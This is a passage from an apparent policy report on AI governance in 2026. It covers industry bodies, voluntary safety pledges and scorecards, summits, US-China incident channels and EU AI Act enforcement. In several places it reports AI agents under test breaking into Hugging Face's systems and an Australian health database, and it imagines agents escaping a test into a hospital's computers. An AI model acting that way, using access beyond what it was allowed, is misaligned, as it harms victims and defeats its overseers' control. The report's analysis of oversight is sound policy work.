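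Two developments in 2026 suggest that members find the channel useful. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet said they would exchange information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Forum, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD. A common adversary makes cooperation easier, but it also makes Chinese companies less likely to share safety information through the Forum.

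Forum membership has not made companies unusually open. Wan and colleagues scored five members in the transparency index, and all five landed in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The index measures public disclosure, so it doesn't test whether private warnings work. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes and need separate systems. This is sensible, and it means that warnings between members cannot replace reports to the authorities or the public. Hugging Face, for example, was not a member when OpenAI's agents broke into it.

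### A standards authority without government oversight

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch a body with a larger role by early 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

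The companies modelled their planned AI authority on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is nominally a self-regulator, but US law requires most brokerage firms to join, a government commission approves its rules, and it can bar people from the industry. No government would oversee the AI authority, and Stan reported that its enforcement powers were still undecided. Without a legal duty to join, a developer that disliked the standards could ignore them and keep selling its models, unless customers or insurers insisted on a certificate.

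Membership is also contentious. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment in the first round. The authority itself would set the thresholds for which models need assessment. Some people in the industry fear this would let three leading companies write entry requirements for their competitors, a concern that competition law also has to address.

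### Do these bodies delay law?

Critics often say that companies create such bodies to persuade governments that legislation is unnecessary. Proving this would require evidence that lawmakers held back from legislating because the body existed, and there is no clear case of that for AI.

The history of the proposed authority only partly supports the criticism. Its three sponsors first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, as 李 reported. This delayed government action, but the sponsors had not originally asked for a delay. Someone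 who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one.

Congress has written AI bills even though these bodies already exist. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

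Companies reply that only they know enough to write workable rules, which is partly true. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) finds that only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as where training data came from and what a model cost. But according to its interviews, developers often give these disclosures low priority unless regulation requires them or a product's success depends on them. Outside researchers test other subjects, including bias and harmful content, more broadly and rigorously than developers do.

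The companies' knowledge is therefore a good reason to involve them in drafting rules, but it doesn't justify letting them decide what to disclose. The ozone panels drew on industry's engineers under a treaty that already limited the chemicals. PAI played a similar but smaller role in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with an existing law.

The industry's standards may gain more influence than its critics would like because of timing. Most measures in the strictest American bill would take effect only 18 months after it passed. The other two bills would rely on independent organisations to test models, and the companies' own authority might already be certifying auditors by then.

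## Whether AI companies have kept their public promises

Until Congress passes one of those bills, the main federal rules on how American companies test and secure frontier models are promises the companies made themselves. The companies have made other promises to foreign governments. Researchers who compared the promises with what companies publish found that the biggest developers have done much of what they promised. But four of those developers have weakened the most important promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

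### Four sets of promises

| Promise | Companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights, share information about risks, label AI-generated audio and images, report on what models can and can't do |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Open to any developer | Eleven actions, including testing, security and labelling |
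| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish a safety framework, stop if safeguards can't keep a model below the thresholds |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 | Adopt internal controls, empower staff to oversee them, hire an outside auditor, set up a board committee |

The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the 2023 promises as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The promises outlasted the order, which President Biden issued and President Trump revoked, and Congress never passed the legislation. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best model, so, taken literally,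 neither applied to the products people were already using.

At Seoul, each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025. The companies choose their own thresholds for when a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. The Hiroshima code has no list of signatories, but organisations can describe how they follow it in reports that the OECD publishes.

The newest promise is a one-page document that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed on 29 September 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before and then circulated a draft. Microsoft and Amazon sent senior figures to the lunch where the others agreed to the document, but neither company signed it, Stan (2026) reports in *'This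 is a start'*. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it sets no penalties.

### Scores for the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed study of the 2023 commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every question separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

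The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst at protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The study also gives a figure of 22.9%, which can't be right because the average could not exceed 20.8% with eleven zeros and no full marks. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

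The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate these, and most of those eight got full marks because they had nothing to label. The other eight still averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would presumably have done this without a promise, to attract customers.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Part of that gap is circular, because Wang and colleagues relied largely on Forum membership to judge whether a company had a channel for sharing information about risks. But that was only one of 30 questions, worth 3.3 percentage points. Selection probably explains more of the gap, since the Forum admits large developers that already do safety work.

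A low score doesn't always mean a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. High scores can also mislead, because vague promises are easy to keep. For the promise to work on "protecting children", for example, Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, which was fair to the companies but raised the average above what a stricter reading would give.

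### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a document by a set date. By late 2025, METR had counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that China's Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, still had no framework, and recommended that France's Mistral, another signatory, publish a full one.

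Some companies met the deadline without doing much. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that applied only to future models. The company said it would release a revised version within three months, but took six.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly every company failed to put a number on the risk it would accept or to say what capability would make it pause. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use.

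### One promise and one company

In the most demanding Seoul commitment, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep its risks below the thresholds. To confirm that a company had kept this promise, outsiders would need thresholds that the company published before testing and that were specific enough for someone else to apply. They would also need each model's test results, evidence that its safeguards worked, and a record of who decided to go ahead and whether anyone could have overruled that person.

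Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, describes capabilities that call for stronger protection, and the company releases long reports of test results with its models. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone build a biological or similar weapon. In 2026 it restricted access to its first Mythos model before releasing Fable 5, with safeguards, to the public. These decisions are better evidence than the framework alone that Anthropic keeps its promises, since it lost money or customers by making them. But in each case Anthropic believed that safeguards or restricted access would be enough, so the decisions don't show what it would do if it believed no measure was enough.

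The thresholds are the weakest part of the record. Reviewers for the index recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Without numbers, an outsider can read all the test results and still not know whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic then dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its framework, published in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. This is a serious argument, because the party that keeps a limit alone gets the worst payoff in the training game described earlier, and a careful company that drops out leaves AI development to less careful ones.

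The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, so Anthropic now promises less in its framework than it did in 2024. It is harder to say whether this breaks the Seoul commitment, because the commitment applies only above thresholds that each company sets for itself. A company that wanted to continue development could raise its threshold instead of breaking the promise.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI's framework has said since April 2025 that it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind now say they could support a pause if the other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time and everyone could verify it. They can't break such a promise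 until someone builds the verification system it depends on, and they have not said what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether it could end.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The institute behind the index campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Robert Trager, graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score is the average across areas, on the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

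| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
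| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" here means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Every company did worse on this than on sharing information. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score was 0.02 below the boundary. The index also measures more than promises. Companies can earn credit for answering the institute's survey, which four of the nine did not do, and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could keep every promise and still lose marks for disagreeing with that call. The reviewers' finding about pause pledges is more useful than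 the letter grades, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' frameworks.

### Reports under the Hiroshima code

In *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025), the OECD analysed the first reports, which came from 20 organisations. More than half were Japanese or American, including NTT, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The rest were from countries such as Canada, Germany and Israel, and included a private school in South Korea. None of the reports came from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

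The OECD found that larger technology companies generally described more developed methods, such as having outsiders attack their models. Tools for labelling AI-generated content were still uncommon outside the biggest firms. Many organisations wanted clearer common standards.

The reports are useful for learning what a company considers normal practice, but they are poor evidence of compliance because organisations choose whether to take part and the OECD doesn't check their answers.

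### Good disclosure and bad conduct

The index rated OpenAI highest for assessing risks, largely because the company ran many kinds of test and worked with various outside testers. Later that summer, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the break-in and that executives had pressed for faster testing. None of this was in the public documents used for the grades. The institute acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are true.

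OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. The next day Sam Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The Seoul commitment calls for this kind of decision, although OpenAI had just had a serious accident and so had other reasons to be careful.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first, short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had been through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. The commitments ask for public transparency but give no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so the dates alone don't establish whether Google broke them.

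### Auditors by the end of the year

The 2026 accord might deal with part of this problem, because an auditor inside a company can see things the company doesn't publish. The accord had no dates at first, but the six companies agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls should monitor models' alignment and prevent the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

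These duties are clearer than most of those from 2023, and journalists will be able to check in January whether each company has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all its own deadlines before anyone had audited a model. The companies will also hire their own auditors, much as members of the Global Network Initiative pick their own assessors.

The accord may not demand much either. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already take some of its steps or had already promised to. Zuckerberg responded to such complaints by saying that the accord is only a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

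The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. California has already turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

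## What talks between governments on AI have produced

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind say they could support a pause if Chinese developers paused too. A joint pause would almost certainly require an agreement between governments. Since 2023, governments have held four large AI summits, opened a treaty for signature and started annual talks at the UN. The United States and China have also promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of this is known to have stopped a developer from training or releasing a model, though much of it had more modest aims.

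The table puts the same questions to each process. "Unclear" means that public accounts leave the point open.

| Process | What governments agreed | Who stayed out | Does it bind? | Who staffs it | What triggers action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Declarations of principle | The US and Britain, in Paris | No | A new host each time | Nothing | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | To protect human rights and democracy where AI is used | China, among others | Yes, for countries that ratify, once five have | Council of Europe officials | Members' periodic reports | The other members |
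| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | To meet every year | Open to all UN members | No | UN officials | Nothing | Nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | To share AI, mainly with developing countries | Major Western democracies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | To warn each other of AI incidents | Everyone else | Not a treaty | Unclear | A serious incident, with no public definition | Nobody, as far as is known |
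| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | To urge more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity | Unclear | No | Unclear | Nothing | Nobody |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Nothing yet | Countries outside the G20, unless invited | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided, though Britain wants independent checks |

### Four summits

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should test new models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of the companies had still not given Britain's testers early access, but by the end of 2024 British and American testers had examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.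 The companies might have allowed this without the summit, since Britain had set up a testing team months earlier.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies made their safety promises, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out when a model's risks become severe enough to need action, and to prepare proposals for the next summit. China attended but did not sign. The ministers did not follow through, so regulators had no common answer when Anthropic and the Commerce Department later disagreed about whether Fable 5's risks were that severe.

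The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no agreed thresholds. Its French hosts gave more attention to investment and public benefit. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the final statement. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little to address national security.

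By the Indian government's count, 88 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, this time including the United States and Britain. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so the American endorsement did not signal a change of policy.

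Over the four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while they agreed to less on safety. This fits the trade-off between breadth and depth in earlier treaties, although four summits are a small sample and each host chose its own theme. The most useful results probably came from work around the summits that didn't depend on the wording of the declarations. For example, Bletchley led to the *International AI Safety Report* and gave governments a reason to set up testing institutes.

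### A binding treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must also assess risks and give people a way to complain. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden.

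The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. No signatory had ratified it a year after it opened for signature. Hoffman's review found that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing, so slow ratification doesn't prove that a treaty has failed. But many of this convention's signatories already had strong rights laws or, like the EU, a detailed AI law, so much of any good behaviour would be explained by which countries chose to sign.

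The exemptions are a bigger limitation for frontier AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Each government can apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or choose other suitable measures. Members will report to one another on what they have done, but the treaty does not provide for inspections of developers. It could help someone wrongly refused a benefit by a public agency's algorithm, but it would do little about a race between AI laboratories.

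### The UN and the American objection

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the UN scientific panel. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027. Governments, companies and civil society exchange experience there, and the two chairs write a summary. Participants don't negotiate a text, which makes it easy for everyone to attend but also lets governments leave without agreeing to anything. The format also gives small countries a hearing they rarely get from AI companies.

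On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every country, held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which called the meeting while chairing the Council, argued that AI puts cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach, which would make it a matter of international security. Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

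Since October 2023, China has officially supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework. In July 2026 it also launched one outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier and offered Shanghai as its base. It presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

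The complaint is partly self-interested, since China wants the United States to loosen its controls on chip exports. But Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Council a practical reason to take it seriously. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems, its staff tried to use closed American models to defend them, but the models' safeguards blocked the staff, so they turned to an open Chinese model. A safety regime that restricted such models would need another way to help people under attack.

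The chief executives who spoke wanted more than the American government did. According to Roytburg, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reports of incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and set up a global alert system. The Council took no decision to carry out these proposals, and the United States, Russia or China could veto one.

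### The United States and China, from Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, who wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models, while China sent mainly diplomats, who objected to American restrictions on chips. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second round.

Six months later, in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and easy to understand, and both governments put it in writing. It probably required little change from either side, because neither is known to have planned to give a machine that decision. It also didn't cover AI used to warn commanders of an attack, which could cause a war even if a person gives the final order. Neither government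 can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

Talks resumed under President Trump. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open discussions on AI between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. However, Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the American and Chinese accounts of the summit. Both governments claimed to have agreed on stability, but Liu found that they meant different things by it, with the United States promoting deals and China promoting a doctrine.

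The first dialogue followed in New York in September, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The two men have more authority than the officials who went to Geneva, which may be why they got further. But they are also their countries' main trade negotiators, so an AI warning system could become one more thing to bargain over, along with tariffs and chips.

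After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, which uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use this term. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American text beside the Chinese one, which uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters only if the two governments interpret the terms differently. For example, if US officials read "super intelligence incidents" as covering only the most advanced systems, the two sides will disagree about when to use the channel.

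China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, a Chinese analyst quoted in the article, thought the emphasis on working-level contact could make relations less dependent on the two leaders.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) is the official Chinese account. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks, and keep AI under human control. Trump mentions superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for cooperation. The only agreement the account records is to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". The account contains nothing on the incident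 channel, limits on military AI or common guardrails.

American officials described more specific results on television. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought "at least minimum guardrails" would be good but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he spoke against strong regulation of superintelligence.

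Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on military AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He described the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and no major operation should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the other two. Without a joint text, it is unclear which rule the two armies are supposed to follow, and the Chinese account does not indicate that Xi accepted any of them in that form. The Lima statement was narrower, but it is better evidence of an agreement because both sides published it.

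Leaders often describe the same meeting differently, and they write official accounts partly for audiences at home. Counting announcements is no more reliable as a measure of what talks have produced. The Center on International Cooperation's article found that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI that week. By either count, governments are paying far more attention to AI than they did a few years ago, but leaders can raise a concern in a speech without acting on it.

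The public record can also understate what talks achieve. If officials had agreed on a list of emergency contacts, they would have little reason to publish it. A government that holds back a risky system after a private conversation may never say why.

### What an incident channel needs

On 10 November, Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents and that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, there was no public record that the channel had been used.

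It is hard to confirm that even the promised November dialogue took place. The Korean news agency Yonhap had understood the White House to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that was right, the dialogue did take place, but only as a few minutes of conversation between presidents, which cannot replace a session of specialists.

The United States and the Soviet Union solved the practical problems in a similar system. In 1988 each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center staffed day and night. That year they also agreed to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours in advance, giving the planned date, launch area and landing area. Because the rule covered every launch, duty officers did not have to decide which ones were important enough to mention.

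China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but it has not guaranteed contact in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defence minister declined a request to speak from the American defence secretary.

AI incidents are harder to define than missile launches. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory escape during a test and get into a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick message that this was an accident could prevent retaliation. But if the United States had to report every such intrusion, China would gradually learn from the reports what the best American models could do. If it had to report only incidents that threatened lives, the message might come after the damage. China would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since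 a spy agency could use the same excuse for a deliberate attack.

These difficulties are probably manageable, because neither government gains from a crisis that starts by mistake. In that respect, the channel is more like the common format for incident reports described earlier than a limit on training. No government would use it to report its own breach of a training limit, so it won't help detect cheating.

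### Two deadlines for 2027

At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres tried to speed up the wider talks. He urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested they start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

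A secretary-general can set a deadline but can't make governments meet it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so nearly eleven of the twelve months will fall under his successor. The climate convention, which governments negotiated in about fifteen months, suggests that such a schedule is not absurd. But that text set no binding limits on emissions, and the United States was willing to negotiate.

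The Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments, companies, foundations and financial institutions to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic amount of computing power. The chips may do more than the deadline to keep those countries interested, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund attracted China and India. Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain, so a framework of safety rules alone would offer them little.

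A week after Bridgetown, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed working through the G20 instead. Britain chairs the group in 2027 and will use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" among its members, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is much smaller than the UN but includes both leading AI powers, the United States and China, along with the EU and large developing countries such as India and Brazil. However, it has no permanent staff and works by consensus, so an American president who opposes global rules could reduce the compact to another statement of principle.

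Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. If talks on the compact stall, Britain could end up with neither the principles nor the bill.

### Small groups or everyone

People who favour small groups can point to the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. After larger disarmament talks had dragged on for years, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the text in Moscow in less than two weeks in July 1963. More than 100 countries later joined. For AI the group could be smaller still, because the United States and China have most of the world's advanced computing power and most of the leading developers. They announced the incident channel four months after deciding to talk.

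The same treaty also shows what can go wrong. France and China had no part in writing it and refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first bomb a year after the treaty, did so until 1980. With AI, a third country could copy a model whose weights are public without running any tests that outsiders would notice. People elsewhere also bear the consequences of what the two leading countries do. Australia, for example, has no place in the US–China channel, although an OpenAI agent got into one of its government health databases.

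A universal body gives those countries a say, and its rules are harder to dismiss as a scheme by the United States or China to protect a lead. It also reaches places where a developer might move to escape the rules. The usual reply is that one powerful government can make it ineffective. The General Assembly could appoint its scientific panel over American objections because the panel only needed to write reports. A limit on training adopted over the same objections would not cover the companies it was mainly meant to restrict.

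Some small groups exist to compete with an outsider. In November 2026 the United States and nine allies concluded a supply-chain pact that excludes China. Members of such a group can offer one another materials, equipment and customers, and can withhold them from anyone who breaks the rules, an advantage the summits lacked. If the members ever agreed on AI safety standards, they would have some means of enforcing them.

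But the pact excludes China, whose agreement a training limit would need most, and exclusion encourages China to become self-sufficient. Bessent said Chinese companies were already ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may legally buy because China was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened the chip restrictions again. That may have been justified on security grounds, but it meant Bessent was asking China to share warnings about its models while the US was trying to slow their development.

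Governments can use both a small group and a universal one if they start with the small one. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a committee of other countries. Those countries secured changes, including the promise to negotiate on disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968. Neither superpower could easily call the treaty a plot by the other, and other countries had some influence on the terms.

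That worked because Washington and Moscow both already wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Washington and Beijing share no such aim on the speed of AI development. They may share one on Amodei's first suggestion, since neither would benefit if a terrorist group used a model to make a biological weapon. A joint draft on that subject would be modest, but other governments would have little reason to refuse it.

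## How regulators work together, and what happens when an AI incident crosses a border

If the United States and China drafted a narrow agreement on biological weapons, regulators would have to carry it out, and they already need to coordinate on AI without one. European regulators work under the same law, while British regulators coordinate mostly through meetings. In the United States, federal and state authorities dispute who may make the rules. Three incidents in 2026 tested how quickly information about AI crosses borders. In each, governments outside the United States depended on what an American company or agency chose to tell them.

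### One European law with many enforcers

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states, but it divides enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the products built on them, such as software that ranks job applicants. If such software treats applicants unfairly because of a fault in the underlying model, the national authority needs the AI Office's help. A board of national representatives tries to keep interpretation of the law consistent.

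Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was among the original signatories. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

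The code turns "undue delay" into deadlines, which run from the day a company learns its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these published powers with President Trump's executive order of June 2026, under which a classified threshold determines which models the US government may preview. But the paper also notes that companies hesitate to give the AI Office access because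 it is a regulator, and that the code calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it.

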